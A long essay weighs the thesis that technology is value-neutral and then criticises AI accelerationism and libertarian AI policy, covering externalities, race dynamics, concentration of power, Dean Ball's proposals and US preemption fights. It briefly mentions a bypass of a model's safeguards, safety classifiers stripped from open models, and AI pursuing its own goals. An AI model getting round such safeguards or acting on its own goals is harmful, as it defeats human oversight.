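One person can use a kitchen knife to peel an orange for someone who is starving, and another can use it to commit a murder. According to the value-neutrality thesis, the peeling is good and the murder is bad, but the knife is neither.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of this view in a 2014 paper, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He claims that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values" (quoted in Miller, *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, 2021). An artifact here is a material object that people made to do something, such as a knife or a bridge. Cities and government departments don't count because they include people, and everyone agrees that people have values.

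The claim that technology is neither good nor bad is about moral value. Sharpening a knife makes it work better, but doesn't make it morally better.

Both sides also agree that objects matter morally only in relation to someone. Miller gives the example of a gun drifting through outer space, which is harmless unless it reaches somebody it can hurt. The two sides disagree about where the values are once people are around. Pitt thinks they are only in the people, while his opponents think some can be in the gun.

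Heyndels points out that Pitt's claim is very strong, because it covers every artifact that anyone could make. A single exception would refute it. But an exception would show only that some artifacts have moral values, and the kitchen knife might still have none. A weaker thesis is that artifacts do have values, but the good and bad ones always cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add these values up, and there is no obvious reason why the total should always be zero.

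### Pitt's defence

Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates people to act. A knife can't have values in this sense because it can't prefer anything, unlike a cook, who can prefer that people eat well.

Pitt then argues that if an object contains values, it should be possible to find them there. Weighing the knife, measuring the blade and testing the steel will not reveal any kindness or cruelty. Pitt asks about the values in roads and bridges: "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

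He also asks whose values they would be. Some people say that the football stadium at Virginia Tech, an American university, represents values. The university's president may see the same building as a source of prestige, the players as a step towards a professional career, and the students as everything they love about the place.

Pitt allows that technology involves values in a trivial sense. An engineer who chooses between a cheaper and a safer way of casting a concrete ceiling has to decide how much safety is worth, and the finished ceiling reflects that decision. But all human decisions involve values in this way, so he thinks technology is not special in this respect.

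Pitt's last argument is about responsibility. He worries that people who blame technology are excusing themselves, and he insists that "You can't blame the machine". Miller replies that calling technology neutral can also be an excuse, since weapons companies escape blame by saying they only supply neutral tools.

Even if Pitt is right that technology is neutral, that doesn't excuse the weapons companies. Making and selling things are actions, and the thesis leaves people responsible for all their actions. For example, it is wrong to sell a knife to a man who has just said he will stab his brother, even if the knife itself is neutral.

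### Miller on values that last

Miller thinks Pitt's definition unfairly settles the matter in advance, because if a value is an endorsement, an object can't contain one by definition. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that is a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. You can value excellent archery, for example, without wanting to pick up a bow. This definition leaves open whether a material object can embody a value.

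Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a function that involves the value, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. For example, some city benches have high bars between the seats that prevent homeless people from lying down and do little else.

The test also works for some knives. A few manufacturers sell kitchen knives with a blunt, square tip, which chop vegetables well but are hard to stab anyone with. If there is no other good reason for the square tip, the knife embodies a concern for safety. An ordinary pointed knife doesn't pass the test, because cooks have many innocent uses for a point.

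*Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'* (Allchin, 2000) compares a baseball bat with a gun. The same bat can be used to play baseball or to commit a racist attack. But a gun with a two-part trigger that requires adult hands is harder for a child to fire, so its design affects who can kill with it.

Pitt could answer that the concern for safety belongs to the designers, and that a square tip is just a shape. By this point, much of the dispute is about words. Both sides can agree that the designers wanted fewer stabbings, that the shape makes stabbing harder, and that a knife cannot care about safety, but they disagree about whether to say that the shape "embodies" safety.

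Miller answers that values built into steel and concrete outlast the people who put them there. The builders of the New York subway gave little thought to disabled passengers. Attitudes have changed a lot since then, but the stairs and narrow platforms remain, and making the whole system accessible would mean digging up much of it. Even small systems can be hard to replace. In 2015, a Commodore Amiga computer from the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning at nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, because a replacement would have cost between $1.5 million and $2 million.

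This is a good reason to be careful with early design decisions, which may be easy to make and very hard to reverse. But it doesn't quite show whether the values belong to the technology or to the people who built it. A river can keep people in wheelchairs from crossing for centuries, and rivers have no values. Pitt could accept everything Miller says about the subway and add that the values belonged to its builders, who are dead, and that the stairs have none.

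Some philosophers argue instead that an object changes the person who holds it. Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, says that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman. Miller isn't convinced that this is true of everyone. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. The American writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger. Both reports are believable, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion about guns from how it feels to hold one.

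### What depends on the answer

Miller argues that the dispute has practical consequences. The main example is the furnaces that the Nazis used in their death camps, which the philosopher Eric Katz studied. They had extra chambers so that the guards could burn bodies faster, and they mixed the ashes of different people because nobody was going to hold a funeral. If such furnaces are evil in themselves, Miller says, nobody should build them in any circumstances. If they are neutral, an engineer has to consider their possible good uses as well as the bad ones, and the good might outweigh the bad in a sufficiently strange emergency, such as the plague of zombies that Miller imagines.

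Miller also mistakenly thinks that such a furnace must have both good and bad uses to be neutral. Pitt's thesis is about where the good and bad are, not how much there is of each. An object can be neutral in his sense even if every use of it is terrible, though expecting only terrible uses is an excellent reason not to build it. This matters for AI too, because calling a technology neutral doesn't imply that its good and bad uses will balance.

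There is better evidence that believing technology is neutral can do harm. Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, admitted after the war that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work. Because technology seemed morally neutral to them, he wrote, they were "without any scruples about their activities". The thesis could still be true, but engineers who accept it have good reason to keep thinking about how their work is used.

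### Heyndels on what makes a knife a knife

Heyndels agrees with Miller that artifacts can have moral values but thinks several of Miller's arguments fail. For example, Miller points out that people often don't notice the values in a design. But something that is hard to notice may still be possible to find. Someone with the right skills might learn from Twitter's code whether the company promotes its owner's posts, even though a person who can't program won't.

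Miller also argues that a danger sign embodies safety because it needs particular physical features to warn drivers, such as a surface that reflects headlights. Heyndels replies that Pitt could accept this and still say that the metal and paint themselves are neutral.

According to Heyndels, Pitt's real mistake is to treat artifacts as mere physical objects. A complete physical description of the kitchen knife would include its mass, its shape and the hardness of its steel, but not that the knife is for cutting. Without that fact, you couldn't explain why a blunt knife is a bad knife, since blunt steel obeys the laws of physics as well as sharp steel does. A knife can malfunction, unlike a pebble, because it has a purpose. To describe something as a knife, you have to say what it is for, and normally also that somebody made it for that purpose.

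This reply is strong because it shows that Pitt asks for too much. Functions don't have a colour or a weight either, but we can still discover them. Biologists discovered that hearts pump blood, and historians use letters and plans to find out what a building was for. If we could find things in an artifact only by weighing and measuring it, we would have to say that knives aren't for cutting.

Heyndels then distinguishes several kinds of function:

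- The original function is what the makers intended. Dutch engineers built sea dikes to protect people from floods.
- A use function is what later users intend. Alfred Nobel probably didn't mean dynamite to kill people, but other people have used it for that.
- An unintended function is an effect that nobody planned. In 2009, a video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but failing to follow a black man's. Heyndels argues that a product like this goes against fairness, even if its designers meant no harm.

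In the clearest cases, an artifact embodies a moral value when its original function deserves moral praise or blame and most of its uses deserve the same. By this standard, sea dikes are good and gas chambers are evil. An artifact's moral value can change if people come to use it mainly for a different purpose. Kitchen knives are a less clear case. People make and mostly use them to prepare food, but that aim isn't especially praiseworthy, so the knives might be slightly good or neutral.

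The weakest part of this account is the step from functions to morality. A knife's function determines what makes it good at its job, but a thumbscrew can be good at its job too. The moral values come from people's intentions and how they use artifacts, which is where Pitt said the values were. Heyndels accepts that an artifact's values come from what people do or from their blameworthy ignorance, and that people remain the proper targets of blame.

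Even so, Heyndels's way of speaking seems better than Pitt's. When we call a law unjust, everyone understands that the injustice comes from what legislators wrote and what officials do with it. We can call a gas chamber evil in the same way. But this shows only that some artifacts aren't neutral. Whether a particular technology is one of them depends on why people built it and what they do with it.

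### Robert Moses's bridges

The most famous counterexample to the claim that technology is neutral is a group of about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, near New York City. The political theorist Langdon Winner described them in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s, ordered them. According to Winner, Moses wanted them low so that buses couldn't use his parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers relied on buses, so the bridges kept them away from the beaches.

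Pitt replies by imagining a drawing of one of the overpasses. If someone points to the height marked on it and calls that Moses's racism, Pitt will ask about the other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, which nobody thinks is racist.

The history is also doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traces Winner's story to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which relied on interviews with one of Moses's engineers and a regional planner. Caro spoke to the planner almost half a century after the events. Joerges concludes that the story "turns out to be counterfactual" and compares its spread to a game of Chinese whispers. In one later version, Moses is an architect and his parkways are the only roads to the beach.

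A *Washington Post* article quoted on the forum Tildes gives some of Joerges's reasons for doubting the claimed purpose of the bridges. The rules already excluded commercial traffic from the parkways, higher bridges would have cost much more, and parks commissioners elsewhere in the country did the same as Moses. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist".

If Joerges is right, the bridges fail Miller's test, because saving money is another reasonable justification for building them low. Miller knows about the dispute and assumes Winner's version for the sake of argument.

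Heyndels thinks the history doesn't matter much, since the thesis says no artifact could ever embody a moral value. An imaginary official who built low bridges to exclude Black families would be enough to refute it. This is logically correct, but it won't persuade Pitt, who would say the racism was in the official and not in the bridge. He would say the same about the real Moses, so the historical facts can't settle the philosophical question.

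Winner's argument therefore still illustrates what a designer could do, but it is poor evidence that designers do it. The benches are better evidence, because hardly anyone doubts what the bars are for. The dispute also helps Heyndels a little, since Joerges and Caro disagree about interviews, costs and traffic rules, which are the right evidence for what a bridge was meant to do.

Whatever Moses intended, a city can repeal a rule against buses much faster than it can raise two hundred low bridges. The bridges would stop a luxury coach too, but they kept out the poor because the poor were the ones who travelled by bus. Their effect therefore depended on the society around them.

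### The other half of Kranzberg's law

The historian Melvin Kranzberg was interested in this kind of effect. The first of six "laws" that he explained in a 1986 article is "Technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral." People often leave out the last clause when they quote him, which makes him sound as if he agreed with Pitt.

Kranzberg explained that technical developments often have effects far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have "quite different results" in different circumstances. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT. It harms birds, but it also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, so using it makes far more sense in a country with a lot of malaria than in one with none.

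In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), Schatzberg writes that Kranzberg's explanation of his first law is disappointing, because it seems to mean only that actions have unintended consequences. Schatzberg proposes a deeper reading in which technology is a human activity rather than a collection of objects, and is therefore full of human values, both good and evil. Aristotle had placed the value of pottery in the pot rather than the potter's work, and left customers to judge the pot. Schatzberg thinks Kranzberg disagreed with Aristotle and saw value in the work itself.

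Kranzberg's own explanation fits the plainer reading better than it fits Schatzberg's. On either reading, quoting only half the sentence leaves out the part accelerationists would need to answer.

"Neutral" can mean two different things. Pitt means that objects contain no values. Kranzberg, on the plainer reading, denies that technology leaves everything else as it was. Both could be right. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* gives an example from Japan, where samurai learned to fight with swords from childhood and their skill supported the rule of the aristocracy. An untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai. The Tokugawa government collected the guns and brought gunmakers under its control, apparently because it feared that guns would fall into the wrong hands. Even if guns contain no values, a government that depended on swordsmen had good reason to care how many guns there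 were.

### From neutrality to speed

Even if Pitt is right that no artifact has any moral value, it doesn't follow that we should build artifacts faster. If technology only increases what people can do, more of it increases what murderers can do as well as what cooks can do.

In a hypothetical town with 1,000 knives, people use 990 for cooking and 10 for attacks. If each cooking knife counts as a benefit of 1 and each attack as a harm of 50, the benefits come to 990 and the harms to 500, so the town is better off by 490. If the town doubles its knives and the proportion used for attacks stays the same, it is better off by 980.

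Now suppose the attacks are worse, and each counts as a harm of 200. The harms come to 2,000, so the town is worse off by 1,010, and doubling the number of knives makes it worse off by 2,020. The knives are as neutral as before. Whether the town should want more of them depends on whether the good uses outweigh the bad ones, and we can't learn that from the neutrality thesis.

Accelerationists want technology to arrive sooner, but its good uses may outweigh the bad only if people have time to prepare. Suppose each attack again does a harm of 50, but the new knives arrive so quickly that the police and the schools have no time to prepare, and the share used in attacks rises from 1% to 2%. The town now has 1,960 cooking knives and 40 attacks, for a benefit of 1,960 and a harm of 2,000. It is worse off by 40, whereas it would have been better off by 980 if the same knives had arrived slowly.

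Waiting also does harm, because people go without the extra knives in the meantime. If the town were starving for lack of them, hurrying might be worth some extra attacks. People who argue for speed therefore need to show that the benefits of having a technology early outweigh the harm from rushing it.

One way to fill this gap is to assume that people notice the harms of a technology and correct them. Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, finds this assumption in an earlier book by Pitt, who expected that a massive mistake with DNA would lead to limits on such research. Shrader-Frechette calls this a laissez-faire attitude to technology and objects that companies and governments often hide their mistakes. The manufacturer Johns Manville covered up the dangers of asbestos for years and put half a million workers at risk, and the Soviet Union tried to hide the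 Chernobyl disaster.

Those examples show that correction can be slow, though we know about both because the truth eventually came out. The assumption that people will correct their mistakes is also separate from neutrality, since someone could think both that knives are neutral and that the town council is incompetent.

Allchin explains that Pitt thought the basic rule of rationality was to learn from experience, which means continuing to assess a technology after people have built it. That takes time, so Pitt wasn't arguing for speed. Allchin adds that enthusiasts who expect only progress break the rule just as much as the critics Pitt complained about.

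### Neutral, mixed or good on balance

Pitt's thesis is rather awkward for the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, since if a knife can't be murderous, it can't be liberating either. Andreessen calls technology "liberatory" and says that advancing it is "one of the most virtuous things that we can do". He comes closest to neutrality there when he says that technology doesn't care about a person's race, religion or politics, but his point is that anyone with a cheap laptop can help build it.

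Andreessen admits that technology has drawbacks. He accepts that machines take choices away from people, but says this loss is "more than offset" by the freedom that material abundance creates. He also says that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", which assumes that technology creates some of the problems. But a solution has to arrive in time. Surgery, for example, can save many people with stab wounds, but only if they reach the hospital alive.

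Three claims are easy to confuse in these arguments:

- Technology is neutral. The knife itself is neither good nor bad.
- Technology is mixed. People do both good and bad things with knives, and almost everyone on either side of the AI debate accepts this.
- Technology is good on balance. Knives do more good than harm, which might be true or false and needs evidence.

Someone can consistently believe all three. Andreessen's remarks from June 2023 and his manifesto could be compatible if he thinks that each tool is neutral and that people mostly use their tools well. The users would then deserve the praise, and "liberatory" would loosely describe what they do.

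The case for accelerationism depends on technology being good on balance, and on that balance being better when development is fast than when it is slow. It doesn't depend on technology being neutral, and it would be easier to make if technology were good in itself. Someone who fully agrees with Pitt's paper might still want to slow AI down because they expect people to use it badly. Neutrality is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is evil in itself, but that debate is separate from the one about speed.

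Showing that technology in general does more good than harm wouldn't be enough either. Knives, vaccines and nerve gas might together do far more good than harm, but that would be no reason to produce nerve gas faster. Accelerationists need to show that AI in particular does more good than harm, and that this is still true when companies rush.

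## The criticism that this is naive libertarianism

Most accelerationists expect markets to find the good uses of AI and discard the bad ones, which critics call naive. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) worry less about the movement's faith in technology than about its "blind faith in markets to guide technological development". They complain that accelerationists want an 18th-century economic system to manage 21st-century technology. The system's age is a weak objection by itself, since courts and parliaments are older. O'Neill and colleagues also think rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth, so they would disagree with Andreessen even if AI didn't exist.

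The charge of naivety combines four arguments: that market prices don't reflect harm to third parties, that competition can push companies into risks none of them wants, that unregulated AI may concentrate power, and that letting it happen is itself a choice about the future, which the public should make. The charge doesn't depend on views about growth.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and prices don't reflect it. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, raised this problem in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed in late 2023. She thought people were starting to recognise the externalities of unbridled growth, such as climate change, and the results of building first and fixing problems later, such as online radicalisation and surveillance.

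Much of White's essay is about motives. She finds it suspicious that Silicon Valley's philosophies all happen to make their followers rich. That is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but people can profit from true beliefs. She also objects that accelerationists assume AGI is close, a claim that was easier to doubt in 2023 than it is now.

Software security is a more specific example. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a company has a more direct financial reason to add features to its software than to make it secure. If hackers get into a hospital through a flaw in its software, many of the victims are patients who never bought anything from the software company.

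Dean Ball, a libertarian who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the argument most clearly. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in May 2026 on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he explains why he wants the state to deal with catastrophic risks. He imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the victims could bankrupt the company and still not recover most of their losses. The company would be no worse off than if the attack had done $1 trillion of damage.

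Suppose that the chance of such an attack is 1%, and that the company could prevent it by spending $20 billion on safeguards. If p is the chance of the attack, D the damage and W what the company is worth, then:

expected damage = p × D

company's expected loss = p × (D or W, whichever is smaller)

The expected damage is $50 billion, so the safeguards are well worth their $20 billion cost. But the company's expected loss is $8 billion, so if it cares only about its owners' money, it will skip the safeguards.

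Lawsuits work better for smaller harms. If the attack did $10 billion of damage and a court held the company responsible, the company could pay for all of it. Libertarians usually prefer lawsuits to regulation, but lawsuits fail for the worst disasters because the company can't pay for all the damage.

A reader of Ball's essay replied that market pressure would make AI companies more careful anyway, because those with a reputation for safety would get cheaper capital and better insurance. This is probably true of ordinary accidents. But a company has little reason to insure itself against damage it would never have to pay for, and its insurer could go bankrupt too.

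Hayek's knowledge problem is a better reply, because a regulator doesn't know the chance of an attack either. If the chance is really 0.1%, the expected damage is $5 billion, and a regulator who insists on the safeguards wastes $15 billion. Regulators who make this mistake with every new model could do a lot of harm.

The reply shows that regulators can get the amount wrong, but it doesn't correct the company's incentive, which in the example is too weak by a factor of six. The reply is therefore a reason to start with rules that produce information. A government can require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results without knowing in advance what the tests will find. The argument about third parties still holds, at least for harms too large for a company to pay for.

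### Races that none of the companies wants

Competition can make AI less safe even when companies bear the cost of a disaster themselves. O'Neill and colleagues write that competition, profit and speed drive AI development and conflict with safety. They don't explain how competition conflicts with safety, but game theorists have a standard explanation, the prisoner's dilemma.

Imagine two AI companies that share profits of $100 billion. If they work at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If one rushes and the other is careful, the one that rushes gets $80 billion and the careful one gets $20 billion. But each company that rushes also creates a risk of disaster, which costs both companies an average of $10 billion. One company's results, in billions of dollars, are then:

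| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 10 |
| Company rushes | 70 | 30 |

Each company earns $20 billion more by rushing than by being careful, whatever its rival does. So both rush, and each ends up with $30 billion, when each could have had $50 billion if both had been careful.

The leaders of the main AI companies have described something similar. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have endorsed the need for ways to pace the most advanced AI, as did more than 1,000 employees of AI companies in July 2026. These statements are only moderate evidence that the companies are stuck in a race they dislike, because a company in the lead that wanted its rivals to slow down would say the same thing.

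A libertarian can answer that companies don't want to destroy themselves. In the example, rushing stops paying once the added risk costs a company more than $30 billion. But this protects people only if the companies judge the risk correctly. If one company estimates that cost at $10 billion and another at $40 billion, the first will rush and take most of the market. With many companies, the most optimistic one tends to set the pace, and its optimism may be a mistake.

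Another libertarian answer is that companies could agree to slow down if antitrust law didn't restrict agreements between competitors. The government may be part of the problem here. But companies that are free to agree on safety might also agree on prices, so somebody would have to supervise any antitrust exemption.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, objects more broadly that societies usually regulate technologies too much, not too little. One good reason to expect this is that people blame a regulator for approving a drug that kills, but hardly anyone notices the people who die while a good drug waits for approval. Nuclear power is a plausible example of over-regulation, since coal has killed far more people.

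Barnett may well be right about most technologies, but there are exceptions, such as leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades after doctors warned about it. Over-regulation also tends to build up over many years, and at the end of 2026 the United States still had no federal standard for AI. A general tendency towards too many rules is a reason to write AI rules narrowly and give them an expiry date, but it doesn't show that AI should have no rules.

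The argument about races therefore still holds for dangers that companies disagree about, because one optimistic company can pressure the others to take the same risks. It is much weaker for dangers that fall mainly on a company's own customers. For example, an airline that skimps on maintenance to beat its rivals will lose business after its first crash.

### Power in a few hands

Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, thinks free markets would lead to a new kind of central control, although Andreessen presents them as its opposite. In his May 2025 Techdirt article, *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, Brock calls Andreessen's vision "fundamentally feudal" because it would let a few technology magnates decide humanity's course without answering to anyone.

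Brock also calls the movement fascist, but the label fits poorly because fascist governments directed industry to serve the state, which Andreessen opposes. His complaint that accelerationists dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as a "decel" is stronger, but people can insult their opponents without wanting to abolish elections.

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick makes a calmer version of the case. He thinks AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy even if it works as intended and makes people better off in the near term. Nobody has to intend harm, because AI only has to strengthen the existing trend towards concentrated wealth. It could do this by weakening workers' bargaining power. Employers and governments have to listen to workers partly because they need them, and a strike is not a threat if AI can replace the strikers.

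Libertarians often reply that regulation concentrates power too. Large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and they often influence the agency meant to restrain them, which economists call regulatory capture. A reader of Hyperdimensional accused the biggest AI companies of wanting rules in place before customers realise that open models, which anyone can download and run, are much cheaper and good enough.

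Rules can favour large companies even if the regulators are honest and nobody plans it. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how the Trump administration came to accept the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Over several rounds of negotiation, Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, programs that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can train such safeguards out of it. A safety standard that Anthropic can meet might therefore put its open competitors out of business.

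Ball adds that the state is a more dangerous monopolist than any company. A company with too much power is also bad, but companies don't usually have armies. Ball expects the national security agencies to try to keep the best AI for themselves once they understand what it can do. He calls this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid", because it would give the government an unprecedented tool for tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits.

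These replies defeat the argument as critics often state it. Unregulated AI could concentrate power, but so could regulated AI, and a government with sole control of AI might be worst of all. A narrower criticism still holds, and Verdon's own proposals illustrate it. Power stays dispersed only if somebody works to disperse it, and neither free markets nor safety rules will reliably do that.

### Choosing by not choosing

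Brock's deeper complaint is that accelerationists treat the future as something that happens to people. He wants technological progress to remain "an ongoing human choice". If a government leaves AI to the market, the choice of what to build falls to investors and a few executives.

O'Neill and colleagues want developers to favour tools that make people more autonomous over agents that act on their own. A company that sells AI to hospitals could build a system that advises nurses or one that replaces them. If replacing nurses saves hospitals more money, investors will probably fund that system. Each hospital then picks the cheaper supplier, and within a few years most patients might be talking to machines, even though nobody asked the public whether this was a good way to care for the sick.

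Libertarians reply that markets let people choose different ends, while a vote imposes the majority's ends on everybody. If some patients want human nurses, a hospital can offer them at a higher price. This is an advantage of markets, and it's why few people want Parliament to decide what restaurants should serve.

But the reply works only when people can opt out. A reader commenting on an article about AI in the magazine Compact joked that if being ruled by the computer is bad, consumers will stop buying the computer. Someone who refuses to use AI can still lose their job to it or suffer if an attacker uses it to shut down a power station.

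Ball has a more democratic reply. In December 2025, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive": the public has an impulse, and the government responds to it. On this view, elected politicians who wait for voters to complain about AI aren't avoiding a choice. Waiting is sensible for most products, but it works only if the government can still undo the damage by the time people complain.

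It is also unclear what the public would choose. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when another firm asked more than 6,000 people about 39 political issues, AI came 29th in importance. Critics who argue that the public has a right to decide would have to accept faster development if voters chose it.

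The argument still works against the claim that leaving AI alone requires no justification. Laissez-faire is a policy with foreseeable results, and its supporters have to defend those results like anyone else. But the argument doesn't show whether the results are bad.

### The dispute over Dean Ball

Ball shows what a libertarian who accepts some of these criticisms might propose. On 4 May 2026, he and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* in The New York Times. The article called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of the most capable models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Many of Ball's former allies in e/acc denounced him as a turncoat.

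Ball answered in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He rejects laws on algorithmic discrimination, addiction and pricing, and most rules on how businesses and consumers use AI. He would repeal whole areas of existing law so that robots and self-driving cars can spread. He opposes pauses and doubts that AI will kill everyone. His one exception is regulation to address catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI.

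He gives four reasons for the exception. Catastrophes are very bad, national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state, and companies have too little incentive to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them. Fourth, the state will certainly get involved once AI becomes a potential weapon, so people who distrust the state should set limits on its role beforehand. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will only delay the state's involvement a little.

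Ball's exception is narrower than his reasoning supports, because it leaves out the danger that an AI system pursues its own goals against humanity's. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks about this danger mainly in terms of incentives, and he considers it fairly unlikely. But the argument about bankruptcy applies no matter what causes the disaster. If there is even a small chance that an AI system could do $5 trillion of damage on its own initiative, its maker has the same weak incentive to prevent it.

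Ball wants private institutions to stand between the state and the AI companies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers who opt in. In exchange, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

This protection takes little from the victims of a $5 trillion attack, who couldn't recover most of the money anyway, but a lot from the victims of a $10 billion attack, which a large company could pay for in full. The plan would replace the incentive from lawsuits where it works best. Whether this is a good trade depends on how strict the certifiers are. If companies can choose and pay their own certifier, they may look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies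 to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to bad ones.

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* attacked Ball's philosophy more than his plan. Ball had written that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. The prospect intrigued him as a classical liberal, a term he uses as a politer word for libertarian, but worried him as a conservative who distrusts top-down projects to remake the world. Compact asked why it worried him only as a conservative, since classical liberals are supposed to hate top-down projects too.

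Compact's larger argument is that libertarians defend free enterprise because it makes everyone richer and keeps the state small, but the AI industry may do neither. Some of the industry's leaders predict that their technology will create a permanent underclass, and many people in the industry think they may be building a singleton, the single unrivalled power that Verdon warned about. If they are right, leaving the companies alone would produce the kind of world government that libertarians fear.

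Ball replied that he doesn't think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. He said that much of that change was imposed on people and that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it, but that it turned out for the better.

The comparison is less favourable to laissez-faire than it looks. During the Industrial Revolution, British workers waited decades for a substantial rise in wages. Things ended up better, but with a good deal of regulation, including Parliament's limits on child labour and working hours. Ball's reply still weakens Compact's charge against him, because the charge is strongest against people who expect a singleton and want to leave the companies alone anyway.

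Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI* goes further and argues that the choice between state and market becomes irrelevant once a superintelligent system exists. That may be true afterwards, but it could matter a great deal whether the people who build the system are hurrying to beat a competitor.

Six weeks after the op-ed, the state did roughly what Ball had predicted. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released Fable, a commercial version of its powerful Mythos model. A few days later, officials learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, and the government imposed export controls on both models for everyone except "U.S. persons". Anthropic couldn't check which users qualified, so it had to take the models down for everyone.

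Ball compares this to a country with no drug regulator that suddenly bans a cancer medicine because a few patients have gone to hospital. The episode supports the libertarian fear of the state. But the government had no strict AI law to abuse, so opposing AI laws was no protection. Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, which gives him a financial interest in the rules he recommends but does not weaken his argument about bankruptcy.

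### Overriding the states

Accelerationists have had many chances to act on their theory since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. That month he revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He then signed an order telling federal agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Both steps reduced what the government required of companies, as a libertarian would want.

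State AI laws were harder to block. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against penalising states over them. That November, Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement. A White House framework of 20 March 2026, as quoted in an opinion piece on ArcaMax, called for faster deployment and for Congress to "preempt state AI laws", which means overriding them with federal law.

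For a while, accelerationists mainly asked for a ban on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them, which Leicht calls "empty" preemption in *Failing the Future*. Later proposals offered something in return. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

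Libertarians can reasonably disagree about preemption. A company that has to follow fifty different laws may spend more on lawyers than on research, and one national rule, or none, would leave it freer. But libertarians also tend to prefer local to national government, because people can move away from a state whose laws they dislike. Verdon's argument for variety also counts against preemption. If nobody knows the right approach to AI, fifty states trying different rules should learn more than Congress would by setting a single rule.

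The White House also pressured individual legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused to give up the issue and won election to the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them.

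State AI laws look likely to survive for now. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, perhaps alongside a federal standard.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In August 2025, Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leicht thinks the plan was to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily against a few of the industry's critics to make other politicians afraid to criticize it.

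Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores was responsible for the RAISE Act, a fairly moderate state law on AI safety. The group spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety rules, including one that Anthropic backed, spent $19 million supporting him.

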